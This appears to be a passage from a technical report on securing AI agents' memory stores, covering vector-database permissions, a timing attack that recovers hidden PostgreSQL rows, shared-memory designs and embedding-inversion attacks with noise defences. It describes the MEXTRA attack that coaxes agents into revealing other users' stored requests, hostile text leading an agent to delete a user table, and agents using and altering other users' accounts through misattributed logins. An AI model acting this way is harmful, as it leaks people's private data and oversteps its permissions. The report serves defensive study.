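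The policy keeps forbidden rows out of the results, but a search may return too few rows. By default, pgvector's HNSW search collects a fixed number of candidates, and PostgreSQL then removes the forbidden ones. In pgvector 0.8.0 and later, operators can turn on a setting that resumes the search until it finds enough permitted rows or reaches a limit.

Other databases check permissions at a coarser level. According to ScyllaDB's *Vector and Text Search Security*, a user needs SELECT permission on a table to search its vectors, MODIFY to insert them, and ALTER to create or drop the index. ScyllaDB keeps its vector indexes on separate machines and checks these permissions before a query reaches those machines. Chroma's Python server got this order wrong. Because ScyllaDB's permissions cover whole tables, an operator who relies on them to separate two tenants has to give each tenant its own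 table.

Amazon's DynamoDB has fine-grained conditions that can limit a caller to items whose key begins with that caller's own identifier, but AWS's *Security and access control* warns that these conditions do not work for vector searches. If an operator attaches one to the search permission, DynamoDB denies the search, which is the safe way to fail. To make the search work, the operator has to let the caller search the entire index. A company that already separates its users with these conditions could easily assume that they also cover its agent's memory.

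### Reading hidden values from response times

Even a correct row-level rule can leak information if the database applies it late. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (August 2026), Espiritu and Cash recovered complete hidden rows from PostgreSQL by timing queries, even though no forbidden row appeared in the results.

PostgreSQL normally applies the security rule before the user's condition. If the condition ran on hidden rows first, it could reveal their values, for instance through the error message from a division by zero. Applying the security rule first is slow, because the server often has to scan the whole table. PostgreSQL makes an exception for operators that its developers class as leakproof, such as "equals" and "less than", which cause no visible side effects. It may run these first, using an index, and apply the security rule only to the rows that match.

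The time still differs. For such a query,

total time ≈ time to find the matching rows + time to apply the security rule to them.

Suppose an attacker asks for memories about customer 4417 and gets no results. The response takes slightly longer if another tenant has such a memory than if none exists, because PostgreSQL has to find the row, apply the rule and then discard the row. Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison had earlier used this difference to test whether a particular value existed. The attacker had to guess each value separately, which is impractical for something like a nine-digit number.

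Espiritu and Cash used ranges instead. The attacker asks whether any hidden number lies in the lower half of all possible values, then in the upper half, and keeps halving each range that contains one. Narrowing a billion possible values down to one takes about 30 halvings. The attacker then combines conditions to find which values share a row, for example by testing whether a recovered social security number occurs with a certain postcode.

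The researchers built a hospital database with a million patients and 10,000 doctors, where each doctor could see only one clinic's patients. The attacker logged in as a doctor, could run any SELECT query on the patient table, and measured query times from another machine. The main version of the security rule looked up the doctor's clinic in a second table. A simpler version read the clinic from a session setting, which took less time and so left a weaker timing signal.

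| Conditions | Accuracy with one measurement per query type | Accuracy with more measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table lookup, no added load, same region | 100% | 100% |
| Table lookup, 95% processor load, same region | 96.4% | 99.9% with four |
| Table lookup, 50% load, attacker about 3,000 km away | 95.5% | 99.7% with eight |
| Session setting, no added load, same region | 72.7% | 95.6% with eight |
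| Session setting, 95% load, same region | 50.5% | 60.2% with eight |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Small errors add up over the 30 steps. The researchers estimate that a test with 99.9% accuracy recovers about 97% of the numbers, while one with 99% accuracy recovers about 74%.

With the table lookup and no added load, a single process recovered 99.99% of the million social security numbers in two and a half hours, using about 40 million queries. The researchers estimated that testing every possible number in turn would have taken almost three days. In a separate test on 100,000 patients, where the attacker already knew the individual values, assembling the complete rows took about 1.3 hours and produced no errors when the attacker started from the social security number.

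Some conditions favoured the attacker, because the whole database fitted in memory and the attacker connected to it directly, without a load balancer. Forty million queries should also stand out in an audit log or exceed a rate limit. But an attacker who wants one particular person's record needs far fewer queries, and those could go unnoticed.

Encryption at rest made no difference. The researchers repeated the timing tests on an encrypted disk and got essentially the same results.

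### The repair, and its limits

The repair makes two changes to confine the search to the tenant's own rows. First, the operator replaces each ordinary index with one that begins with the tenant, here the clinic, followed by the column it originally covered. Similarly, a telephone directory sorted by town and then by surname lets a reader find a name in one town without searching the pages for others. Second, the operator writes the clinic lookup directly into the security policy, so that PostgreSQL's query planner can use the clinic to choose the right part of the index. The original policy put the lookup inside a function that the planner could not analyze.

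With both changes, the attacker's accuracy fell to between 49% and 52.5%, no better than guessing. With only the new indexes or only the new policy, it stayed at 100%. Operators should also check the query plan to confirm that PostgreSQL uses the tenant first.

This repair doesn't suit every policy, because a rule that depends on complicated facts about each row can't always be expressed as the first column of an index. It also requires many new indexes on a table with many searchable columns, and it slows queries by staff who are allowed to see all tenants. Espiritu and Cash conclude that post-filtering is fundamentally flawed where users can run rich queries such as ranges and combined conditions.

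They found a related leak in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used text-search systems. These systems score a document partly by how rare the search words are across the whole collection, including documents the user can't see. An attacker who stores a document and watches its score can therefore learn about hidden ones. Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the query and the record it scores. An agent that combines vector search with keyword scores could still be exposed through those scores.

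### Does the leak extend to vector indexes?

All the PostgreSQL tests used ordinary indexed columns, not vector indexes. The results therefore apply directly to metadata stored with an embedding, such as a date, session or customer number, if those columns are indexed and the table's policy resembles the one the researchers attacked. The attacker also needs a way to run queries with conditions on these columns and time the answers. An agent that writes its own SQL could provide one, although its language model's response time would add a lot of noise. Someone who steals the agent's database login and can choose the identity it presents has little need for a timing attack.

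In HoneyBee's baseline, PostgreSQL searches everyone's vectors and applies the security rule afterwards, which is one of the conditions the attack needs. But the timing difference would take a different form in a vector search. A condition on an ordinary column can match no rows, which makes the answer measurably faster, whereas a nearest-neighbour search always finds candidates. The server therefore applies the rule to about the same number of rows whether or not a hidden note closely matches the query. If the server keeps searching until it has enough permitted results, a cluster of hidden notes near the query should make it slower. Neither HoneyBee's experiments nor those of Espiritu and Cash tested whether an attacker could measure this reliably.

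Simple post-filtering may leak information even if the attacker can't measure response times. An attacker could store ten memories that closely resemble "Company A to acquire Company B" and then run a top-10 search for that sentence. If only nine come back, a hidden record may have taken one of the ten places. The approximate index sometimes misses a record even when nothing is hidden, so the attacker would have to repeat the test with different wording. Fetching extra candidates would hide the gap in this simple case but slow the search.

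A separate index for each tenant should prevent both kinds of leak between tenants because, as with the tenant-first index in PostgreSQL, the search never reaches another tenant's records. PostgreSQL can do this by splitting the table by tenant and building an HNSW index on each part. HoneyBee's shared partitions and VEDA's impure indexes don't offer this protection because, to save storage, they mix records that different roles may read. An operator could use them among colleagues in one company and still keep a separate index for each customer.

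## Memory shared between users: the Collaborative Memory design

PostgreSQL's row-level policy does not protect private memories when an agent saves everyone's notes through one service account, such as agent_service. Every row then has agent_service as its owner, so the policy matches every row and can release one employee's notes to another, even though the database has applied it correctly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. A junior developer asks a project-management agent about a project's financial risks. The vector search finds a restricted salary file, and the agent uses its contents in the answer because the retrieval step never compares the developer's permissions with the file's access list. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the user, query and document for each retrieval, and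 watching for users who send unusually broad queries to retrieve as many documents as possible.

Shared accounts also tend to have more rights than any one task needs. *MAP* (2026), a study of the servers that connect agents to databases, describes a case in which hostile text led an agent's workflow to select an administrative command. The account had the necessary rights, so the database accepted the command and deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The audit log recorded an administrative operation by a valid account.

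Ordinary code in the agent's software should take the user's identity from their login session and pass it to the database. If the language model supplies the identity instead, text in the prompt could cause the model to supply another user's.

### How much of other users' data an agent gives away

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured how much one user could extract from an agent whose memory holds everyone's past requests. The attack, MEXTRA, uses only ordinary messages to the agent. Each message asks for the past requests that the agent has just retrieved as examples, in a form that fits the agent's normal output, because some agents don't reply in free text. A shopping agent, for example, may only be able to click and type on a web page. Each search retrieves just a few records, so the researchers had a language model write many differently worded messages to retrieve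 different ones.

The tests used two agents built on GPT-4o, each with 200 stored requests. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing and running code, and RAP shops on a simulated website.

| Result of 30 attack messages | EHRAgent | RAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records retrieved per message | 4 | 3 |
| Different stored requests retrieved | 55 | 27 |
| Different stored requests extracted | 50 (25% of the memory) | 26 (13%) |
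| Extracted when the messages did not specify a suitable output form | 36 | 6 |

The agents revealed nearly everything they retrieved. Overlap between searches limited the attack, so 30 messages to EHRAgent retrieved only 55 different records out of a possible 120.

EHRAgent normally finds records by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. When the researchers switched it to cosine similarity with RAP's embedding model, extracted requests fell from 50 to 20. But an attacker who knows that an agent uses cosine similarity can add topic words to each message to steer the search. With 50 messages to RAP, this raised the number of different records it retrieved from 35 to 84, although the agent did not output all of them.

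As EHRAgent's memory grew from 50 records to 500, the number of requests leaked to an attacker who sent only 30 messages rose from 31 to 59. The researchers conclude that a larger memory is riskier. This is true of the total, but any one request was less likely to leak, since the share that leaked fell from 62% to 12%.

Neither agent separated its users' memories, and the researchers expect that separating them would limit the attack. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) considers agents that do separate them, with an attacker who works through a malicious tool that the agent calls.

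Shared memory can also cause harm without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store. In their main setup, the five notes the agent retrieved included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required. They varied the wording, the search method and the number of results, but only splitting the store by user removed the problem.

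The agents seldom used these logins. Misuse was much more common in a stress test where the memory lacked the user's own login for an app and presented someone else's as the user's. In that test, seven models used the wrong login in 80–94% of runs, and some changed the other person's account. Writing the owner's name into each note cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Much of the misuse returned when the name was wrong, so the name has to come from an authenticated source. So et al. treat the names as a second layer behind access control, because the other person's password is already in the prompt by the time the model reads the name.

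### How Collaborative Memory decides who may read a note

Giving each user a separate memory would prevent these leaks, but colleagues would lose the benefit of each other's work. If an agent had already researched a supplier's delivery times for one employee, it would have to repeat the research for the next. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for sharing only what current permissions allow.

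The permissions form two graphs, which administrators can change at any time. One links each user u to the set A(u, t) of agents that the user may call at time t. The other links each agent a to the set R(a, t) of resources that the agent may use at that time, such as databases, document collections and forecasting tools.

The system stores memories as fragments and attaches a permanent provenance record to each one. The record for a fragment m gives its creation time, the user it came from, the agents that contributed to it, A(m), and the resources they used to create it, R(m). When user u asks a question through agent a, the agent may read the fragment only if

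A(m) ⊆ A(u, t)  and  R(m) ⊆ R(a, t),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The user must currently be allowed to call every agent that helped create the fragment, and the agent answering must currently be allowed to use every resource behind it.

Suppose a personnel agent created a fragment from the salary file. The junior developer may call only the project agent, so the first condition fails. A manager may call both agents. If the manager asks through the project agent, which can't open the salary file, the second condition fails. If the manager asks through the personnel agent, both conditions hold and the agent can use the fragment.

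Each fragment goes into one of two tiers. The private tier serves only the user whose conversation produced the fragment, and the shared tier can serve others who pass the test. A write policy determines what enters each tier. In the experiments, a language model extracted useful facts for the private tier and general knowledge for the shared tier, with instructions to remove anything specific to the user from the shared version. A read policy selects from each tier the fragments most similar to the question. It can also redact them, but in the experiments it passed them on unchanged.

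The rule has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't link users directly to resources. In one experiment, a financial analyst was not allowed to call the market agent and so could not read that agent's fragments, but could call a decision agent with access to the same market database. Permission to call an agent gives the user access to whatever data the agent can reach, which is the service-account problem again.

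Second, the rule protects information from restricted resources better than information that users type themselves. If an employee tells the project agent about a pay dispute and the agent uses no resources in responding, R(m) is empty. The second condition then always holds, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If the write policy puts the dispute in the shared tier, anyone who may call the project agent can read it. The only safeguard is then relying on the language model to choose what to remove, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their models may sometimes breach the policy. This gap is serious because much of what agents remember comes from conversation.

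### What the experiments measured

The first experiment tested how much work shared memory saves. Five users asked questions from a set of 2,556 about 609 news articles. When half of the questions were common to all users, shared memory reduced calls to resources by up to 61% compared with separate memories. When three-quarters were common, the reduction was 59%. Accuracy stayed above 90% on average. All users had full permissions, including access to all six specialist agents, so the experiment did not test access control.

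The second experiment used 200 invented business projects and four job roles with different permissions. Sharing memory also reduced resource calls here. The projects had no reference answers, so Rezazadeh and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

The third experiment changed permissions as it ran. Five users asked five agents the same 100 science questions at nine stages, as the researchers first added links between users and agents and then removed them.

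| Stage | User–agent links | Accuracy | Resource calls per question | Fragments used from the shared tier per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 3.25 |
| Fifth | 25 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 13.10 |
| Ninth | 5 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 6.75 |

Accuracy rose as users gained access and fell as they lost it. The system made about an eighth as many resource calls at the ninth stage as at the first, because it could reuse what it had stored. Repeating the same questions made reuse unusually easy, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a workplace.

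The logs showed that users reached only the agents and resources that the current graph allowed. This evidence is narrower than the paper's claim of strict privacy compliance, because a log of calls doesn't show whether a shared fragment contains a name or a salary that the write policy failed to remove. The researchers did not plant secrets and search for them in the answers, nor did they simulate a MEXTRA-style attempt to extract other users' fragments. They list the synthetic queries and the small numbers of users and agents as limitations, and call for better tests with several users.

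*GateMem* (2026) tests agents on 91 long conversations among several people, with 2,218 hidden checks. It scores usefulness, access control and forgetting what users ask the agent to delete, and finds a consistent tension among the three across a range of memory systems and models. *AIM* (2026) proposes a later design in which a model classifies each memory as private or shared and the index enforces that label. The index can do this reliably, but it can't correct a memory the model has mislabeled. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) found little leakage when it probed a shared memory holding invented personal facts, but warns that this does not justify using shared memory without access control.

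### A summary of one public and one restricted note

Agents often condense several memories into one, and it is not obvious who should be allowed to read the result. Suppose a store holds two notes about a project called Harbour. All staff may read the first, "Harbour launches in October," but only managers may read the second, "Harbour's two senior engineers get a 15% raise in September." The agent combines them into "Harbour launches in October, a month after its senior engineers get a 15% raise."

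One option is to label the summary with the permissions of its strictest source, so that only managers can read it. If each source has readers the other lacks, the right label covers only the people who may read both. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for memory shared among agents. Collaborative Memory's rule has the same effect if the provenance record lists every agent and resource behind the summary. But the paper defines this record as covering only resources used while creating the fragment, and does not specify whether a fragment written from older fragments inherits their recorded resources. If it doesn't, the summary could lose its link to the restricted source.

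Intersections shrink quickly as sources are added. If a summary draws on five notes, each open to a random half of forty employees, only about one person (40 / 2⁵ = 1.25) can read it. When no reader remains, MAP-Graph lets only the agent that wrote the summary read it. But when the summary's sources have no recorded permissions, every agent working on the task can read it. A company should deny access by default in that case, because otherwise a missing provenance record exposes a restricted summary to every agent on the task.

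The second option is to split the summary into a version for managers and a version for everyone. The agent should write the public version from the public note alone. If it instead uses a language model to remove the raise from the full summary, the result might be "Harbour launches in October, despite higher staff costs", which still reveals part of the secret. Collaborative Memory takes this riskier approach when it uses a model to strip personal details for the shared tier. Splitting also requires a separate summary for each group with different permissions.

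The third option is to discard the summary, keep the two original notes, and write a new summary for each question from the notes that the person asking may read. Only the original notes need permissions. Answers take longer and cost more, especially when the agent has to condense months of notes. When the agent answers a manager's question, it must also avoid saving that answer as a new memory that everyone can read.

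Splitting is practical for a company with a few stable groups, such as managers and other staff. When permissions differ from person to person, splitting would need too many versions, and discarding is safer. Strict labelling is the simplest to run, and employees can still find the launch date in the original public note.

Merging duplicates needs a different rule. *Agentsensus* (2026), which builds shared memory for characters in simulated stories, uses a language model to judge whether two records are equivalent. If the model judges that they are, the system keeps the shorter text and gives it to the owners of both. This union of permissions is safe when the records mean the same thing, since each owner already knew the content. But if the model judges "Harbour's engineers get a raise" and "Harbour's engineers get 15%" to be equivalent, the system keeps the second, and the owner of the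 first learns the amount.

### When someone loses access

Suppose a manager moves to another department and loses access to the note about the raise, or the company withdraws the note altogether, for example because an engineer asks it to erase the information. The three options require different work.

| Choice | One manager loses access | The company erases the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label with the strictest source | Update the label on the summary and on anything derived from it | Delete the summary, or rewrite it from the public note |
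| Split | Update the managers' version; leave the public version alone | Delete or rewrite the managers' version; leave the public version alone |
| Discard | Change only the original note's permissions | Delete the original note |

In all three cases, the operator also has to check caches and saved answers. A summary may have been used to write a later summary, so the system needs a record of the whole chain. Database controls cannot take back what the manager has already read or copied into an email.

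Collaborative Memory checks the current access graphs each time a user asks a question, so removing a user's link to an agent takes effect at once. A system that copies permissions onto each summary has to update every copy after a change. But Collaborative Memory controls access only by agent and resource. To stop one manager from seeing one note, the administrator would have to move the note into a separate resource with its own agent, or remove the manager's access to everything else the agent has produced.

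MAP-Graph copies permissions when an agent writes a memory. When an administrator revokes a source, the system immediately recomputes the records that refer to it directly, along with any that already list it as a problem in their ancestry. It finds more distant descendants when it next evaluates how far to trust them. It marks affected memories, keeps them for audit, and blocks high-risk actions that rely on them. In Wang and colleagues' tests on 2,700 synthetic tasks, removing the permission filter made the system more useful but allowed unauthorised reads, which the overall success score did not reflect.

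Marked memories still contain the restricted text, so marking doesn't fulfil a request for erasure. In *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), each summary is a new record with links to its sources, and the system can follow the links to delete a source and everything that depends on it. This removes the raise from every summary, but it also removes any public facts in those summaries, which the agent can rebuild from the remaining notes. Both approaches depend on complete provenance, which can also help detect tampering.

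### What a product leaves to the application

A company that buys memory software still has to do much of this work itself. Oracle's *Security Considerations*, in the documentation for its Agent Memory software, describes the user_id sent with each search as "a scoping value, not proof of identity".

| Check | Who carries it out |
| --- | --- |
| Each search names one specific user | Oracle's standard search function, which rejects a search without a user or with exact matching turned off |
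| The named user is the person asking | The application |
| That person may read or write the memory | The application |
| Only trusted code can use lower-level functions that allow broader searches | The application |
| Deletion covers summaries and extracted memories as well as the original messages | The application |

Oracle's own check prevents the common mistake of forgetting the user filter and searching everyone's memories, but it can't catch a program that passes Alice's user_id while serving Bob. By default, a search within one conversation can also return notes from the same user's earlier conversations with that agent. This helps continuity, but a developer who wants to keep conversations separate has to narrow the search.

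A product that checks identity itself may not do so everywhere. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that several of them had helped to build. The service kept different customers' data apart throughout. Within one customer's data, however, an agent could fetch a memory by its identifier even if the memory's permissions excluded that agent. The code identified the calling agent but did not use that identity to decide whether to allow access. The operator fixed the fault during the study. Chroma's Python server had a similar flaw, looking up collections by identifier without checking the tenant. Operators should therefore test direct lookups as well as searches, using an account that should be refused.

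## Recovering text from stored embeddings: the vec2text attack

An embedding can reveal the text it was made from, though operators may guard it less strictly than the text because a list of 1,000 numbers looks meaningless. Unlike decrypting a text, recovering it from an embedding takes no key. Anyone who can run the same embedding model can test a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stored vector. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack based on this idea, using software called vec2text that can often reconstruct a short text word for word.

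### Guess, compare and correct

The attacker starts with a stolen vector e and access to φ, the embedding model that produced it. Many stores use the same few commercial models, so access may take no more than an account with the provider. The goal is to find

x̂ = the text x with the highest cos(φ(x), e).

If the embedding of a guessed text has a cosine similarity of 1 with the stored embedding, the guess is almost certainly right, since Morris and colleagues found no evidence that different texts with near-identical embeddings were a problem in practice. An attacker can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows 30,000³², or about 10¹⁴³, texts of 32 tokens, which is roughly two dozen English words.

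vec2text narrows the search with two language models. The first turns the stolen vector into a rough guess. The software embeds that guess and passes four things to the second model, the corrector: the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. The corrector writes a better version, the software embeds it, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass.

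| Round | Birth date in the guess | Birthplace | Occupation | Similarity to the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

By the third round, the guess was missing only a comma. Vec2text can make these corrections because it compares the embedding of each guess with the target embedding. After 50 rounds, it had recovered 52.0% of a set of test texts exactly, while a version that was not given the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 4.2%.

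Both models learn from millions of pairs of texts and vectors. The attacker can produce these pairs by running public text through the embedding model. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million passages of 70 tokens each with OpenAI's service cost $35 at 2023 prices.

### The 2023 results and a replication

Vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open embedding model. It used 50 rounds of correction and a beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round instead of one. Without the beam search, it recovered 40.6%. When the embeddings came from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens.

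Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the attack and got 94% for GTR-base and 8.1% for the longer OpenAI passages. They also found that the attack works best on texts similar in length to its training texts. The only OpenAI version available to them was trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered just 4.8% of the 32-token passages. An attacker trying to recover short notes would therefore do better with a model trained on short texts.

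Many agents condense conversations into short notes, such as "Send monthly invoices to Dana Osei, accountant". The shortest texts in the 2023 tests were Quora questions of about 16 tokens. Of the kinds of text that vec2text had not been trained on, these were the easiest to reconstruct, with 66% recovered exactly. A store of short notes may therefore reveal more than a store of long document passages.

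Passwords are also short, and people paste them into chats. Seputis and colleagues tested the attack on passwords from a 2015 leak and recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium and 4% of the hard, although the attack had not been trained on passwords.

### Commercial embedding models in November 2026

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and tested GTR-base for comparison. The tests used 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. For each embedding model, they trained the attack on about 8.8 million web passages. Training against OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which is within reach of a small company or a determined individual.

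The table gives the share of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The number in brackets is BERTScore, a score out of 100 for how close two texts are in meaning, calculated using a language model.

| Category | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% (97.9) | 31.6% (96.2) | 14.8% (93.7) |
| General instructions | 24.5% (95.1) | 18.5% (93.7) | 11.1% (92.5) |
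| The general instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% (91.5) | 12.6% (88.7) | 8.1% (91.1) |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% (90.7) | 9.9% (89.0) | 9.0% (87.4) |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% (67.7) | 7.0% (47.1) | 6.0% (60.9) |

The general instructions are probably the closest of the five to what people type to an agent. An attacker with the OpenAI embeddings of 1,000 such instructions could expect to recover about 245 of them word for word.

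The health-related texts are questions and requests that contain words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not patients' records. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to reconstruct, but they didn't test this. They also didn't run the attack without the vectors, so they can't separate the text recovered from the vector from the text the language model would have produced anyway. Common phrasing could explain why the attack gets "What are the symptoms of" right, but the name of the disease still has to come from the vector.

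The paper warns against ranking embedding models by these figures. It tested one attack on English text, trained the attack once per embedding model, and reports no margins of error. The attack made at most five corrections and used no beam search. Such choices can have a large effect. The attack recovered 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings here, compared with 92% in 2023. The texts and training data also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but 47.4% is clearly not the upper limit on recovery.

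### Exact words, topics and facts

Exact match is a strict measure of a leak. The third guess about Nabo Gass revealed everything in the sentence but would have failed. BERTScore is too lenient. Even unrelated English sentences often score in the low 80s with the language model used here, so 87 is less impressive than it sounds. A reconstruction that names the wrong accountant could also score in the high 90s.

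In one of Elaasar and Lopes's sample reconstructions, the original text asked about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults, and the attack returned a question about the symptoms of type 2 diabetes and its treatment. An insurer would learn the sensitive part, the person's interest in type 2 diabetes, from either question. The study didn't measure how often the attack recovers names, numbers or other specific facts.

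The 2023 study tested vec2text on clinical notes with invented names, and the attack recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of whole notes. Some names came back slightly wrong, as when "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson". That would be enough to identify a patient from a hospital's list, but a wrong digit in an account number would make the number useless. The risk to an operator at a given error rate therefore depends on what the notes contain.

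### What the attacker needs

Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares their requirements, and the table below combines that comparison with results for OpenAI embeddings. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The studies used different texts, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

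| Attack | Text–vector pairs needed | Access to the embedding model | Reported recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vec2text, 2023 | Millions | Yes | 60.9% exact at about 32 tokens |
| *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, 2024 | About 8,000, leaked | None | ROUGE-L of 22 |
| ALGEN, 2025 | 1 to 1,000 | Only to make the pairs, if none have leaked | ROUGE-L of 41 with 1,000 pairs |
| Zero2Text, 2026 | None | Yes, during the attack | ROUGE-L of 26 |

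The second attack, from *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), trains an imitation of the victim's embedding model and never queries the real one.

ALGEN, by Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, translates between embedding models. The attacker first trains a text generator on public text, using an embedding model of their own. They then take a few texts whose vectors in the victim's model they know, and embed the same texts with their own model. If the rows of E_V are the victim's vectors and the rows of E_A are the attacker's, the translation is the matrix W that minimises

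‖E_V W − E_A‖².

This is ordinary least squares, which a computer solves in one step. The attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and feeds the result to the generator. ALGEN can't compute E_A without the matching texts, although Raelijohn and colleagues list it as needing only leaked vectors.

With a single pair, the attack scores a ROUGE-L of about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. Chen and colleagues emphasise that this is partly successful, but the threat is more convincing with 30 pairs, when the score passes 20. The score drops if the attacker has trained the text generator on a different kind of text from the stolen notes. For OpenAI's ada-002, it is then about 19 even with 1,000 pairs.

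*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no training and no text-embedding pairs in advance. A small public language model proposes candidates for the next word of the hidden text. The attack scores them with a local embedding model and sends only the most promising to the victim's model. It uses the replies to update a translation matrix like ALGEN's, then chooses the next word. Kim and colleagues report much better results than vec2text, but they limited vec2text to 1,000 training pairs. An attacker with millions of pairs would do far better with vec2text than their comparison suggests.

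The drop from needing millions of text-embedding pairs to needing none helps attackers less when the embedding service is public, because millions of pairs already cost very little in 2023. The newer attacks matter more when the embedding model is private, when the subject of the stolen notes is unknown, or when the attacker wants results without days of training, but they generally recover less of the wording.

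Operators can't rely on the embedding provider to notice an attack from repeated queries, because some attacks don't need them. The method in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructs text from the vector alone, without sending each new guess back to the embedding model.

Keeping the model's name secret is a weak defence too. A vector's number of dimensions rules out many models, and Raelijohn and colleagues could identify the right one among 13 candidates by comparing which documents a search system returned. Their method assumes that the attacker has the same documents, so it suits public collections better than an agent's private memory.

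### Where inversion adds to the risk

Most stores keep each memory's text beside its vector, so an intruder who can read full records has no reason to reconstruct the text from the vector. UpGuard's researchers, for example, could read documents directly in open Chroma databases.

Inversion becomes important when someone can get the vectors but not the text.

| Where the vectors are | Why the text may be missing | What inversion adds |
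| --- | --- | --- |
| Main store, full record | It usually isn't | Almost nothing |
| Outside search service | The customer sends only vectors and keeps the text | The provider, or a thief who breaks in, could read the notes |
| Export for testing or analysis | Someone removed the text to make the file "anonymous" | It can undo the removal |
| Backup of the index alone | The text is in another database with its own backup | A stolen backup reveals content |
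| Cache of embeddings | The software stores vectors under codes to avoid paying for them twice | The cache becomes a second copy of the notes and queries |
| Interface that returns vectors | The caller has no permission to read the text field | The caller can get around the permission |

The last case is easy to create by accident. PostgreSQL can let an analyst read a table's embedding column but not its text column. Even if the database enforces this correctly, the analyst could still reconstruct many of the notes. Most agents need only the text of the results, so the operator can configure searches not to return vectors.

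If a user asks the agent to forget a note and the software deletes the text but leaves its vector in the index or a cache, an attacker can still recover part of the note from the vector. The same happens when a filter removes a password from the text after the software has computed the embedding. The filter has to run first, or the software has to embed the cleaned text and delete the old vector.

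Morris and colleagues conclude that operators should protect embeddings as they would the raw text, and Elaasar and Lopes recommend access and retention rules that match the source. The evidence supports both recommendations. Exact recovery is far from certain, especially for long texts, but an operator can't know in advance which notes an attacker could recover exactly. A vector should therefore have the same confidentiality label, permissions and deletion date as its text, and every export or backup should keep them. For example, if only managers may read the note about the engineers' raise, no one else should be able to fetch its vector.

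### Adding noise to the vectors

One proposed defence changes each vector slightly before storing it:

stored vector = φ(x) + λε,

where ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. Ranking notes by similarity depends mostly on large differences between vectors, while exact wording depends on small ones, so a little noise should harm the attacker more than the search.

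There is little room for error in choosing the noise level λ. For a vector of length 1 with n entries, the cosine between the original and the noisy version is about 1/√(1 + λ²n). With GTR-base's 768 entries, λ = 0.01 gives a cosine of 0.96, but λ = 0.1 gives 0.34, at which point the noise overwhelms the meaning. The same λ lowers the cosine more for vectors with more entries.

In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 noise test on ten datasets. Chen and colleagues tried noise as a defense against ALGEN.

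| Test | λ | Effect on usefulness | Effect on the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues, vec2text | 0.01 | Search quality falls by about 2% | Match with the original wording falls to 13% of its previous score |
| Morris and colleagues, vec2text | 0.1 | Search almost completely fails | Recovery also collapses |
| Feng and colleagues, vec2text | 0.01 | Search score, from 0 to 1, falls by at most 0.013 | Share of words in common falls from 69–98% to 36–44% |
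| Chen and colleagues, ALGEN | 0.01 | Classification accuracy falls from 74.5% to 67% | ROUGE-L falls from 38 to 36 |
| Chen and colleagues, ALGEN | 0.05 | Classification accuracy falls from 74.5% to 49.5% | ROUGE-L falls from 38 to 21 |

At λ = 0.01, noise nearly stops vec2text from recovering text word for word and barely harms search. About 36–44% of the words still match, and although some are common ones such as "the", that may be enough to reveal the topic. The noise hardly affects ALGEN, probably because it only ever recovered the approximate content. Its accuracy figures come from 200 test examples, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

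These tests also favour the defender, because the attack was trained on vectors without noise. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who trains on noisy vectors might do better. Software that embeds the same note several times with fresh noise weakens the defence further, because an attacker can average the copies, and averaging four halves the noise.

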